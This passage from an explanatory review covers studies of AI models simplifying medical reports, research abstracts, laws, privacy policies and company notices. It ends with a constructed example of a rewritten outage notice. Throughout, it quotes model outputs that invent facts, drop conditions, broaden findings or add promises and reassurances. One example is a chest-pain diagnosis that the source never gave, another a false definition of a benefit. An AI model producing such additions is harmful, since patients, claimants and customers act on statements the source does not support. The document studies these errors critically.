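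- The rewrite gave chest pain as the reason for coming to hospital. The original account of the stay never mentioned chest pain.
- Some abbreviations and laboratory numbers were wrong, which is closer to substitution than to addition.

Only the reviewer who found the chest pain saw a safety risk. But a patient who reads that her dizziness has improved may not mention it again, so this addition could also do harm.

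Four is probably an undercount. One comment in the "other" group was about a rewrite that mentioned "water pills for heart problems" and listed heart problems among the events of the stay. The patient had only gone back to taking their usual medicines, but the reviewer thought the wording suggested a new episode of heart failure. The two doctors who read the same rewrite also agreed only 48% of the time on whether it deserved the top mark.

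The originals averaged 1,520 words and the rewrites 338, and Zaretsky and colleagues think the pressure to be brief caused many of the omissions. Hallucinations were much less common but worried them more, because patients can also get the original and find whatever the rewrite left out.

### Radiology reports

Simplifying a radiology report usually makes it longer, because the original is so terse. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (Proff, Salam and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists wrote 60 fictional reports in German, 15 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. Three models from June 2024 simplified every report, producing 180 rewrites. The originals averaged 56 words and the rewrites between 244 and 275, depending on the model. The rewrites were longer partly because the prompt required five parts, including a simple explanation, and required the models to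 explain each medical term at its first mention. It also instructed them to avoid new diagnostic statements.

Two radiologists reviewed the rewrites together. They looked for errors that could harm a patient and for "formal inaccuracies" that would not change how the disease was interpreted or treated.

| Model | Harmful errors | Reports with a harmful error | Formal inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
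| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 of 60 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 5 of 60 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8 | 6 of 60 | 4 |

The table does not separate additions from omissions, but the examples in the definition of a harmful error are all things a model writes rather than leaves out. They are a wrong diagnosis, such as liver cancer instead of tumours that have spread to the liver, and an incorrect explanation that points to a different disease or makes the disease sound worse. In their discussion, Proff and colleagues also mention that a model may make a finding sound less serious by calling a tumour "small".

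GPT-4o made no harmful errors, which is a good result, but 60 reports are too few to rule out occasional harm. A model that made a harmful error in one report out of 25 would still have about a 9% chance of making none in 60. The reports were also fictional and contained only the reason for the examination and the radiologist's conclusions, so the study did not test the models on long or disorganized files.

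Twenty-one laypeople rated how easy the texts were to understand, on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals scored 1.5, GPT-4o's versions 4.4, Llama 3's 4.3 and Mixtral's 4.1. The difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3 was not statistically significant, although Llama 3 had made five harmful errors and GPT-4o none. The ratings didn't measure accuracy, and a wrong diagnosis can be as easy to understand as a correct one.

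### Surgical reports

In *AI‐driven simplification of surgical reports in gynecologic oncology*, Riedel, Meyer and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to simplify the reports on 20 women who had just had abdominal surgery for a known or suspected tumour. They did not edit the reports first, so the abbreviations and spelling errors remained. Three specialists who had not taken part in the operations rated the simplified reports from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for ease of understanding, 3 for accuracy and 2 for completeness.

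These ratings do not show how much GPT-4 added. Raters judged accuracy by whether the facts matched the current scientific literature and whether the statements were logical, so a rewrite could score well while misreporting what the surgeon found. The completeness rating covered both missing information and unnecessary details, so a low score could mean either.

Riedel and colleagues do print a passage from one report beside its rewrite, both translated from German. It describes what the surgeon saw on opening the abdomen, and comparing the two versions line by line is more informative than the ratings:

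| Surgeon's report | GPT-4's version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour nodules in the omentum, on the small intestine and on the peritoneum | The same places, with the omentum described as a layer of fat in the abdomen | Explanatory addition |
| A tumour mass involves the left adnexa (ovary and fallopian tube) and part of the small intestine, including its inside | A larger tumour mass is "near" the left adnexa and the lower small intestine | Weaker claim, with a detail missing |
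| Diaphragm, liver, spleen and one part of the peritoneum are clear, and the uterus and right adnexa look normal | Liver, spleen and "other abdominal areas" appeared normal | Broader claim |
| The surgeon can feel one hardened lymph node on the left | The lymph nodes on the left "were enlarged" | Substitution |

Patients need the added explanation of the omentum, and none of the other changes is dramatic. But the patient reads about several enlarged lymph nodes when the surgeon felt one hard node. The phrase "other abdominal areas" also replaces a list of particular organs with a general reassurance, in a passage that has just described tumours in several parts of the abdomen. Translation may partly explain a single word such as "near", but it probably doesn't explain the change from one node to several.

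The patients did not share these reservations. Each received both versions of her own report, in random order and without being told which was which. Eighteen of the 20 understood GPT-4's version well or very well, while 18 understood the original poorly or very poorly. All 20 agreed at least partly that the simplified report was a valuable addition to the doctor's spoken explanation, but only one thought the original was.

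### What a comprehension test can show

The evidence that simplified reports help patients includes tests of understanding as well as patients' own impressions. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test how well 576 people without medical training understood five real, anonymised documents in German: an MRI report, a CT report, a surgical report, a pathology report and a discharge summary. Each person saw one document in either its original or its simplified form.

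People answered 82% of the questions correctly after reading a simplified version, compared with 62% after reading an original. The largest gain was for the discharge summary, from 62% to 89%. The gain for the pathology report, from 51% to 61%, could be due to chance.

Stephan and colleagues also checked the texts themselves. In the autumn of 2024, they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, rewrite each document ten times, with a prompt that told it to keep all clinically relevant information and not to fabricate content. They concluded that none of the 50 rewrites had lost or invented medical information. The evidence about losses is stronger, because they listed the findings, diagnoses, procedures and results in each original and looked for every item in the rewrites. Such a checklist reveals omissions but not inventions, since an invented detail matches no item on it. The team also reviewed the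 rewrites for factual accuracy, but independent medical experts did not check every one in detail.

The comprehension scores can't fill this gap either. Stephan and colleagues based the questions on the reports and asked both groups the same ones. If a rewrite conveys every fact the questions cover but adds that the patient's dizziness has improved, its readers can get full marks and still believe something false, because none of the questions are about dizziness. Equal or better comprehension therefore doesn't show that a rewrite is equally faithful. To detect additions, a test would need questions that the original doesn't answer, with "the report doesn't mention this" as the correct answer.

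The readers also saw only one rewrite of each document, which the team had confirmed to be complete. A hospital might therefore expect this gain in comprehension if someone checked every rewrite before a patient saw it.

Patients' trust in a summary does not seem to depend on whether anyone has checked it for errors. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* describes a randomised study in which 61 patients compared original MRI reports with ChatGPT's summaries. The patients found the summaries easier to read and more useful, had fewer follow-up questions, and trusted them as much as the originals. This is a good outcome if the summaries are accurate. But patients who trust a summary this much and have fewer questions for their doctor are less likely to discover an error in it.

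### Leaflets and other patient education materials

Hospitals also use models to simplify general information about diseases and treatments. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of such texts, found in searches up to July 2025. All 31 measured readability, but only 20 checked whether the content was still correct or complete. None asked laypeople whether they understood the simplified texts.

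The review reports accuracy of between 48% and 100%. The 48% comes from a study of seven radiology leaflets, in which experts judged whether Gemini's versions were accurate or suitable. They called at most 14% of the versions inaccurate, so much of the shortfall presumably concerned suitability. Eight studies of GPT-4 found no factual errors. Another put its accuracy at only 52%, and this was also the only study to deal exclusively with Spanish texts. GPT-4 might have been less reliable in Spanish, but one study can't separate the effect of language from that of its judges and methods.

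The review reports one favourable result on additions. In a study of 48 orthopaedic texts, human raters found no extraneous information in the versions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2. General leaflets may be easier to simplify accurately than patient reports. They contain common medical knowledge that appears many times in a model's training data, so anything the model adds is likely to be true. The model has no such knowledge of what a surgeon found in a particular patient.

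Several studies in the review measured faithfulness with software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The rewrites usually scored as highly similar or "near identical" to their sources. These scores cover the whole text, so one invented sentence in a long leaflet would barely change them.

### Research abstracts: the PLABA track

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) contains the most careful comparison of language models with human writers for research summaries. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, sets shared tasks on which research teams test their systems. In 2023 and 2024, one task was to rewrite medical abstracts for the general public, sentence by sentence, so that a reader could trace every statement to its source.

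In 2023, four people (three of the researchers and a professional science writer) also rewrote each abstract. Experts in science writing then scored the versions without knowing which were human. For accuracy they judged three important sentences from each of 40 abstracts, and compared them with the abstract itself, not with medical opinion in general. The best system was a baseline that the organisers had built on GPT-3.5, a model that was already being replaced at the time. These are its scores out of 100, beside those of the human versions:

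| Writer | Completeness | Faithfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 baseline | 98.7 | 96.6 | 91.5 |
| Human version 1 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 97.3 |
| Human version 2 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Human version 3 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 90.7 |
| Human version 4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 89.6 |
| Human average | 96.2 | 96.3 | 93.6 |

GPT-3.5 scored slightly above the human average for both completeness and faithfulness, although two of the four human versions were more faithful. An earlier group of judges had given the same GPT-3.5 rewrites 94.9 for accuracy, the average of completeness and faithfulness, and the second group gave them 97.7. This 2.8-point difference is about twice the model's lead over the human average, so the lead is too small to mean much. The comparison does show that a model of that generation could be about as accurate as expert writers on most sentences.

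Yet the same system also produced a clear fabrication when simplifying an abstract about neck and shoulder pain in 308 Japanese women who had recently given birth. GPT-3.5 received the abstract one sentence at a time, each with a label for the original and a label for the simple version. After simplifying the second sentence, which describes the participants, it continued the pattern by making up a results sentence for the original abstract and then simplifying that too. The invented passage said that 61.4% of the women had pain and that the causes included age, earlier pain and work. The model had not yet received the real results. The actual abstract lists the women's mental state, breastfeeding, a history of premenstrual syndrome and anaemia during pregnancy. The rewrite reported these correctly a few sentences later, so it contained two different lists of causes, both stated with the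 same confidence.

A system can have a high average score and still produce a failure like this. Among 120 sentences, one that is completely unfaithful lowers the score by less than a point. The judges assessed only three sentences per abstract, so an invention elsewhere would not have affected the accuracy score. Ondov and colleagues did not search all the output for fabrications, so nobody knows how many there were. They fear that such errors may be more dangerous in a system that is usually right, because people learn to trust it.

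In 2024, the judges assessed every sentence of all 400 abstracts, in 19 submissions from eight teams. Accuracy ranged from 74 to 98. The most accurate submission came from a small model trained on Cochrane's plain language summaries, but it scored only 49 for simplicity, the second-lowest score. It may have been accurate largely because it changed little. A system based on GPT-4o had the best overall score, with 93 for accuracy and 92 for simplicity. There were no human versions that year, so only the 2023 results allow a comparison with experts.

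The 2024 round also included a rare test of explanatory additions. Teams had to find the difficult terms in an abstract and supply a simpler word, a definition or an example. Five submissions included these additions, and experts scored their accuracy between 81 and 96. Ondov and colleagues warn that examples need particular care. Adding "such as Parkinson's" after "neurodegenerative diseases" is correct in general, but it can mislead if the abstract is about other diseases.

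### Plain language abstracts

Medical writers increasingly use a model for the first draft of a plain language abstract, a one-page summary of a study. In *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025) compared drafts that ten writers wrote from scratch with drafts they revised from a model's version. The model's versions came from either ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, or a custom system that combined GPT-3.5 with medical language tools. The results need some caution because two of the nine researchers work for Sorcero, a technology company, and the custom system is proprietary.

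Three reviewers, who did not know how each text was written, rated texts that began with a model's draft as more accurate on average than texts the writers produced alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy averaged 4.0 for texts that began with ChatGPT, 3.9 for those that began with the custom system, and 3.5 for those the writers produced alone. Starting from the custom system's draft also cut the average writing time from 165 to 98 minutes. In a separate part of the study, two experts gave 48 unedited drafts from the custom system an average of 4.55 out of 5 for quality, but they did not rate human drafts on that scale for comparison.

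Human writers also make mistakes. In an abstract about COVID-19, a medical writer wrote "COVID-19 virus", although COVID-19 is the disease caused by the virus SARS-CoV-2. The custom system's version described COVID-19 as "another type of virus", as if it were separate from SARS-CoV-2.

Alongside these scores, McMinn and colleagues describe several odd additions that they noticed during the work. They did not count them, so the list shows what can happen but not how often:

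- Models tended to put results into the background and methods sections, where the source had reported none.
- A model turned a description of the people in an obesity survey into a survey about long COVID, whatever the temperature setting.
- A model insisted on calling breast cancer patients women, although men can have the disease too, and no change of prompt or settings stopped it.
- Some models inserted "only" before a number, as in a survival of 10 months in one group but "only" 3 months in the other.

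The misplaced results resemble the fabrication in the PLABA track, in that both appeared when the model was writing about a part of the study that comes before the results. The custom system had a model summarise each part of an abstract separately, so the model may not have had the results in its input when it wrote the background. But McMinn and colleagues don't say whether the misplaced results came from the custom system or from other models.

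The inserted "only" is the smallest addition on the list and probably the hardest to notice. Both numbers are correct, but "only" makes the difference between them sound important. Whether it is important depends on the statistics and on how ill the patients in each group were.

### Findings that become broader

A summary can also go beyond its source without adding a single new fact. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models and looked for three ways of broadening a finding:

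- A generic statement, such as "parental warmth is protective", describes a whole category of people or things without any number or limit.
- The present tense turns what happened to the participants into something that happens in general.
- A recommendation tells people what to do, where the source only described what the researchers found.

Researchers concluded from a diabetes trial that once-weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were taking other medicines. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it added the word "safe", which was not in the researchers' conclusion.

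Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are less serious. In another summary, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with a lower rate of certain cancers, where the source had "was associated". Many editors would accept that change. The researchers judged only whether the broader claim went beyond the source, not whether it was justified. Their prompts asked for summaries rather than plain language, so the results apply to simplification only indirectly.

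The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one. One prompt asked only for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
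| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The accuracy prompt made broad conclusions more likely in every model that received it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly doubled the odds across all models. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind, but they did not test this. Length is another possible cause. One broad claim is enough to count against a summary, so if a prompt leads to longer summaries, more of them will contain such a claim even if each sentence is as careful as before.

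The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet look better than it was. It had 40 summaries with broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts, while ChatGPT-4.5 had 41. The difference from the originals was narrowly significant for ChatGPT-4.5 and narrowly not significant for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in practice the two performed alike.

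Human writers did better than the models. For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new research for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones, which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. This is a demanding comparison, because the specialists were writing for readers who expect caution, and other human writers, such as those in a university press office, might well have done worse.

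In this study, most of the newer models generalised more than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human preferences may be one reason. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. The newer models that Belem and colleagues tested still often changed how certain a finding sounded, which is a slightly different fault but suggests that the problem persists.

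## Laws, public services and texts for people with intellectual disabilities

A single condition in a law or an official letter can decide whether the text applies to the reader. Suppose a council offers a grant to tenants who have lived in their home for a year and own no other property. If a rewrite mentions only the year, a tenant who owns a second flat would conclude that she can have the grant. Deleting the second condition has added an entitlement that the source text does not support, even though the rewrite contains no invented fact. Dropping an exception or a deadline can have the same effect.

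Changing one word may be enough to alter what a legal text seems to promise. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which mean the same in everyday language. In Quebec law, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle can also move by human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, and an insurance policy that replaced "automobile" with "vehicle" might seem to cover bicycles.

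Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 French passages from Canadian insurance forms. Five law students then scored each rewrite from 1 to 10 for how well it kept the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. The errors described in the students' instructions include hallucination, such as promising cover for a risk that the clause doesn't mention, and omission, such as leaving out the maximum amount the insurer will pay. Both of these errors lead the policyholder to expect more than the contract gives her.

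The students gave the same score only 26% of the time, and their agreement was 0.10, where 0 is the level expected by chance. They saw each passage without the rest of the contract, which may explain some of the disagreement. Two of the five were consistently stricter than the others.

### Statutes and privacy policies

The largest count of errors in simplified law comes from Vietnam. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, Le (2026) chose 60 difficult articles from the country's penal code, civil code and land law. Le prompted four models, all from 2024 or earlier, to explain the articles in simple terms with a practical example. Each model explained each article twice, which gave 480 explanations. Five law students marked the errors, and an explanation could contain several.

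| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented information or legal consequence | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 | 71 |
| Missing exception or limitation | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 85 |
| Missing core condition, right or duty | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 | 80 |
| Legal term explained wrongly | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 | 98 |
| Critical nuance lost | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 | 73 |
| Self-contradiction | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 20 |
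| Example that doesn't match the article | 4 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 57 |
| Example with a wrong legal conclusion | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 | 110 |
| All errors | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 | 594 |

Of the 594 errors, 71 are inventions, or about one for every seven explanations. The 85 missing exceptions also matter here, because a rule stated without its exception gives a right or imposes a duty where the law does not.

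Errors were most common in the examples. An example is an explanatory addition, but the prompt in this study asked for one, so including it was not a fault. Each example applies the law to a situation the article never mentions, so the model has to work out the result itself, and in 110 cases it got the law wrong. A layperson may well remember the story about the two brothers and the inheritance better than the rule, and may reason from the story to their own case. Le recommends that legal professionals check the examples from every model.

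Le calls Grok-1 the safest of the four models because it made the fewest errors. But it also invented more than any other model and dropped exceptions about as often as the rest, so it was not obviously the safest choice for a publisher worried about false entitlements. Claude 3 Opus made the most errors but had the highest score for legal accuracy (4.71 out of 5), possibly because examples made up only a tenth of that score. The students were not practising lawyers, and all four models are now old, so the proportions are more useful than the totals.

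Privacy policies are contracts that almost everyone accepts and few people read. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of IEEE, an engineers' association, and asked it questions. This is not quite simplification, but the model had the full text and only had to explain it. Several answers went beyond the policy:

- Asked whether users can opt out of data collection, the model answered yes. The policy lets them correct their data and unsubscribe from messages, but it does not mention opting out of collection.
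- Asked why IEEE collects each kind of data, it explained that emergency contacts are for "ensuring your safety". The policy lists emergency contacts among the data but gives no purpose for them.
- Asked whether IEEE would erase a user's data under the GDPR, the European data protection law, it again began with yes and left out the exceptions.

The first answer adds a right, and the second adds a limit on what IEEE may do with the data, since a reader would take the purpose it gives as the only one. When Dewri asked for purposes "explicitly stated in the policy", the model answered that the policy stated none for emergency contacts.

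The third case is more awkward, because the exceptions are in the GDPR but not in the document. The model added them when Dewri asked for a comprehensive answer, and that answer was better for the reader. An organisation that wants only what its source text supports would have to forbid such additions or add the exceptions to the source text first.

Four questions about one policy are too few to show how common such answers are. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) describes an assistant that answers people's questions about websites' privacy policies. Researchers found problems in 60 of its 368 answers, though 17 of these came from the software around the model, which had, for example, copied only part of a policy. Five answers contained hallucinations. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025), which reports the same counts,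 gives an example in which the model assured a user that PayPal undergoes external audits of how it anonymises data, although the policy doesn't mention them. In 12 other answers, the model repeated the policies' marketing language and added reassuring conclusions, which irritated some participants. Even if such conclusions contain no false facts, the sender of an official letter would probably not want them added.

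### The University of Washington study

Plain-language versions of laws and policies matter most to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, who may have no other way to read about their benefits or a ballot measure. In the United States, disability organisations write many of these versions. For *Beyond Readability Metrics*, a University of Washington study, Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people who do this work at three of these organisations. Organisation A is a state council on developmental disabilities, Organisation B explains bills and ballot measures to disabled people in more than a dozen states, and Organisation C is a national network of university centres.

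In August and September 2025, five of the 11 also reviewed AI rewrites while thinking aloud. They chose 12 documents that their organisations had already simplified by hand, and the researchers had GPT-4o simplify the originals. The reviewers raised these concerns:

| Problem | Share of the 12 documents |
|---|---|
| Missing definitions | 92% |
| Accuracy, including changes to meaning or to legal wording | 42% |
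| Structure that didn't follow the organisation's conventions | 33% |
| Erased information | 25% |

One of the accuracy problems was in a text about second-degree murder. The original defined it as an unlawful killing by an act "imminently dangerous to another and evincing a depraved mind". In GPT-4o's version, the offence "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more". This leaves out both the killing and the state of mind, and a reader could conclude that someone who robs a shop has committed second-degree murder. Kumar and colleagues don't explain where the list came from. In many American states, a killing during a robbery or kidnapping can count as murder, so the two crimes may have come from a neighbouring passage or from the model's training. The words "and more" make the error worse by turning a definition with fixed limits into an open list. Organisation B does not allow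 that phrase in its own texts and requires writers to name and define every item.

GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake of adding too little. The reviewers found 54 technical terms that needed explaining, and GPT-4o explained none of them, although the prompt included an instruction to define any complex term the model kept. The prompt also included an instruction not to "add, infer, summarize, or hallucinate information". That instruction didn't prevent the murder rewrite, but it may have led the model to leave out definitions, since a definition is itself an addition. If so, a general ban on additions has a drawback, at least for readers who depend on definitions.

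The study did not count additions separately, so an invented right and a slightly distorted one would both count as accuracy problems. Five of the 12 documents (42%) had such problems, but a sample of 12 is too small to estimate a rate. The reviewers also knew that a model had written the texts, and they did not review human-written versions in the same way, so the 42% cannot be compared with a human error rate.

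The researchers measured the reading level of 33 documents that people had simplified, from Organisations A and B and two other groups. They used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which gives an American school grade. The originals averaged grade 14.7 and the simplified versions 10.2. Only one of the 33 reached grade 6, although the published guidelines recommend grades between 3 and 8. Organisation B's target is grade 5 at most, but its texts averaged 11.1 because it kept legal terms it considered necessary for accuracy.

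The practitioners nonetheless described their texts as successful, based on feedback from their communities. They may be right, but Kumar and colleagues did not test any of the texts on people with intellectual disabilities, so some of those readers may still find them too hard. The figures do suggest that experienced writers rarely reach grade 6 with legal material, which is the level the researchers' own prompt asked for. A model can reach it by replacing the legal term, and the murder rewrite is an example of what it may use instead.

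### Organisation B's workflow

Organisation B produces plain-language versions almost daily when legislatures are in session. Its process has six stages:

1. Staff scan the bills in each state.
2. A colleague reviews whether a bill is relevant.
3. They create a document with links to the source.
4. Automated tools (Goblin Tools and Diffit) produce a first draft.
5. Staff use their knowledge of policy to simplify the text.
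6. Two analysts review the result, which brings together expertise in policy and in accessibility.

Staff also copy the original text beneath the simplified version. This lets a colleague or reader check a sentence without searching for the bill, and makes a missing condition easier to spot.

The organisation tried using AI for policy text and stopped. One staff member was not satisfied enough with the output to continue, and the organisation concluded that checking the output took more effort than using AI saved. This seems to conflict with the fourth stage, since both drafting tools use AI. Perhaps the organisation still accepts rough drafts from these tools but no longer asks a chatbot to interpret the law, though Kumar and colleagues don't say so.

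Someone at Organisation A, which still uses AI, made a similar complaint. She could fix the jargon in a draft, but then she was "essentially doing the whole job anyway". Some of her first documents had taken five or six attempts, and she checks for odd errors, such as a change to the organisation's name. A member of Organisation C was more positive and called the model's version a start and a frame of reference. The evidence that AI saves no time comes from a few people's experience, and none of them reported timing the work. It is consistent with the nature of the texts, though, because any clause in a bill may contain a condition, so a reviewer has to check even the sentences that look harmless.

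### A wrong fee in a search result

A government rewrite can also be wrong when the model has added nothing. In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, Di Tunno and Starr (2026) describe a case from the UK's Department for Business and Trade in which a Google AI overview gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, the fees for incorporating a company have been £124 by post and £100 online.

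The software searched the web and wrote an answer from what it found, though nobody had asked it to simplify a text. According to Di Tunno and Starr, it took the figures from an old, unmaintained page on GOV.UK, the government's website, because that page mentioned charities and the current guidance on fees did not come up for the narrower query. The overview was faithful to its source but factually wrong, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

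The same can happen in an ordinary simplification if someone pastes in last year's leaflet. To fix its source texts, the department looked for guidance pages that had no owner, no updates in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time, and immediately found 150. It chose to redirect them instead of adding banners saying they were out of date, partly because people in its user research had skipped over such banners. It is also testing a plan to review certain pages at least every six months.

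In a reply to a reader's comment, Di Tunno mentions another error, in which Microsoft's Copilot added a duty. It said that owners who let out a holiday home must have an energy rating of E or higher, but whether they need that rating depends on several factors. The answer improved after the department published a page listing the relevant rules. Nobody reports where Copilot got the stricter rule.

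### The dispute over AI in plain language

Organisation B stopped using AI for one kind of text. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an American organisation run by and for autistic people, wants everyone who writes plain language to avoid generative AI altogether. It said so in a statement, *ASAN Says No: Generative AI in Plain Language*, published on 29 July 2025.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) reports in its newsletter, *ASAN July Update*, that it told AI programs to write in plain language and that they made "big mistakes". The newsletter does not name the programs or describe the mistakes. Kumar and colleagues summarise the concerns in ASAN's statement as changes of meaning, lost details, and text that looks simpler but is less accurate or less usable. ASAN also argues that plain language works because disabled people help to write it and draw on their own experience,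 so the work doesn't need AI.

Rylin Rodgers, in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material* (2026), argues that AI tools can give disabled people access to documents that nobody would otherwise simplify. Writing a good version by hand takes training, money and several rounds of testing, whereas a model can produce fifty drafts at almost no cost. Rodgers also points out that chatbots, unlike finished documents, can answer questions. Someone reading a benefits guide can privately ask what "means-tested" means, then ask for an example. Rodgers is Microsoft's director of disability policy and recommends its products by name, so her employer has a commercial interest in her argument. She does, however, call human review of the drafts "nonnegotiable".

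Both sides want all writing to be easy to understand or to have a version that is, which is the ideal according to the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's training slides, *Plain Language for Non-Profits/Government* (2026). That goal is still far from being met. Weintraub, a self-advocate who works for a national disability association, writes that she still goes to many disability meetings where she doesn't understand what people are talking about.

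Rodgers's article also provides a small test of her case. It ends with an Easy Read version, a format with very short sentences and a clear layout, which she generated with AI. Most of it follows the article well, but a comparison turns up some changes of exactly the kind that matter in texts about rights:

| Subject | Article | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| European law | Product instructions and documentation must be understandable | "information must be easy to read, understand, and use" |
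| SSI, an American benefit | Mentions it without a definition | "a U.S. benefit for people with low income or few resources" |
| Human review | "nonnegotiable" | People "should review text made by AI" |

The first change turns a duty about products into a right to easy information of every kind. Readers need a definition of SSI (Supplemental Security Income), but the one added is wrong. A claimant must have a low income and few resources, and must be disabled, blind or at least 65. Someone who relied on the glossary might apply for a benefit she can't get. These mistakes were printed in a magazine about disability, below an article that insists on review. We don't know what Rodgers asked the model to do or how closely anyone checked the result, and a person could have made the same mistakes.

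Research could settle the factual part of the disagreement. Nobody has yet compared how often AI drafts and human versions mislead readers with intellectual disabilities, or tested whether those readers end up better informed than they would with no simplified version. It is also unclear whether reviewing a draft takes less work than writing one. Telling the model who the reader is, as Rodgers advises, may not help. In a small test by the editor and trainer Hema Thakur, described by Disability Horizons, GPT's output was more or less the same whether or not the prompt mentioned cognitive disabilities. Later models may respond differently.

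Better data would settle only part of the disagreement between ASAN and Rodgers. Even if a model made no errors, ASAN could still hold that disabled people should write the texts meant for them, and Rodgers could still hold that a person has the right to use whatever tool helps her read her own mail. They are also partly discussing different uses. ASAN addresses people who write and publish plain language. Rodgers also considers them, but her best argument concerns the reader at home with a document that no organisation will ever simplify.

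The safeguard she insists on is missing in that situation, because no specialist reviews an answer that a chatbot gives in private, and the reader usually can't check it either. Published text can also go unreviewed. Eye-Able, which sells accessibility software for websites, describes its plain-language tool as highly reliable and says it works without manual review.

Kumar and colleagues think it would be paternalistic to tell people with intellectual disabilities not to use language models, but careless to promote the models without warnings. They ask developers to state plainly how far users can rely on a model for legal, medical and policy texts, and to help users recognise when an answer needs checking.

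## Customer notices and support replies

When a company sends out a rewritten notice, customers will take every sentence as the company's own statement. By contrast, when a patient pastes her own report into a chatbot, a wrong sentence may mislead her, but it doesn't bind the hospital. The additions that matter most in a company's notice are promises, causes and internal details. Customers can hold the company to a promise. A stated cause, which may also indicate who was to blame, can affect claims for compensation. An internal detail reveals something the company had kept private, and the company can't take it back.

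### A constructed example: the export notice

This example is constructed, not taken from a real company. A software firm lets customers export their records as files. One morning its engineers write:

> Error rates rose in the export service. We have applied a mitigation. Some exports from 09:10 to 10:40 may be incomplete. We are continuing to monitor.

The firm asks a model to put this in plain words and gets:

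> A database overload in our export service has been fixed. No data was lost, and we will re-run any missing exports by tomorrow.

The rewrite is easier to read, but almost everything in it has changed:

| Source text | Rewrite | Label | What the firm now owes or has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no cause | "A database overload" | Unsupported addition (cause) | A correction if this is wrong. If it is right, customers now know which component failed and that it couldn't cope |
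| A mitigation is in place and monitoring continues | "has been fixed" | Stronger claim | An explanation if the errors come back |
| Some exports "may be incomplete" | "No data was lost" | Unsupported addition (assurance) | Possibly compensation, if a customer relies on this and uses a faulty file |
| "incomplete" | "missing" | Substitution | Help for customers who have a partial file and think the notice isn't about them |
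| 09:10 to 10:40 | No times | Deletion | An answer to everyone who asks whether their export was affected |
| Mentions no further action | "we will re-run any missing exports by tomorrow" | Unsupported addition (commitment) | The work itself, for every affected customer, by the deadline |

"Owes" here means what customers can fairly expect. Whether they could enforce it depends on the contract and the local law.

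"Fixed" is probably an attempt at a simpler word for "mitigation", which means a step that limits a problem without necessarily removing its cause, such as moving work to other servers. Everyday English has no single word for that. The engineers didn't say that no data was lost. The claim may be true, since an export can lack half its rows while the original records are still intact in the database, but a customer will probably take it to mean that her file is fine.

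The promise in the last sentence of the rewrite creates the most work for the firm. To keep it, the firm has to find out which exports failed, and it may not know. Some records will have changed since the morning, so a new export may not match the one the customer wanted. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "tomorrow" ends at different times in Tokyo and Toronto.

A faithful version is possible:

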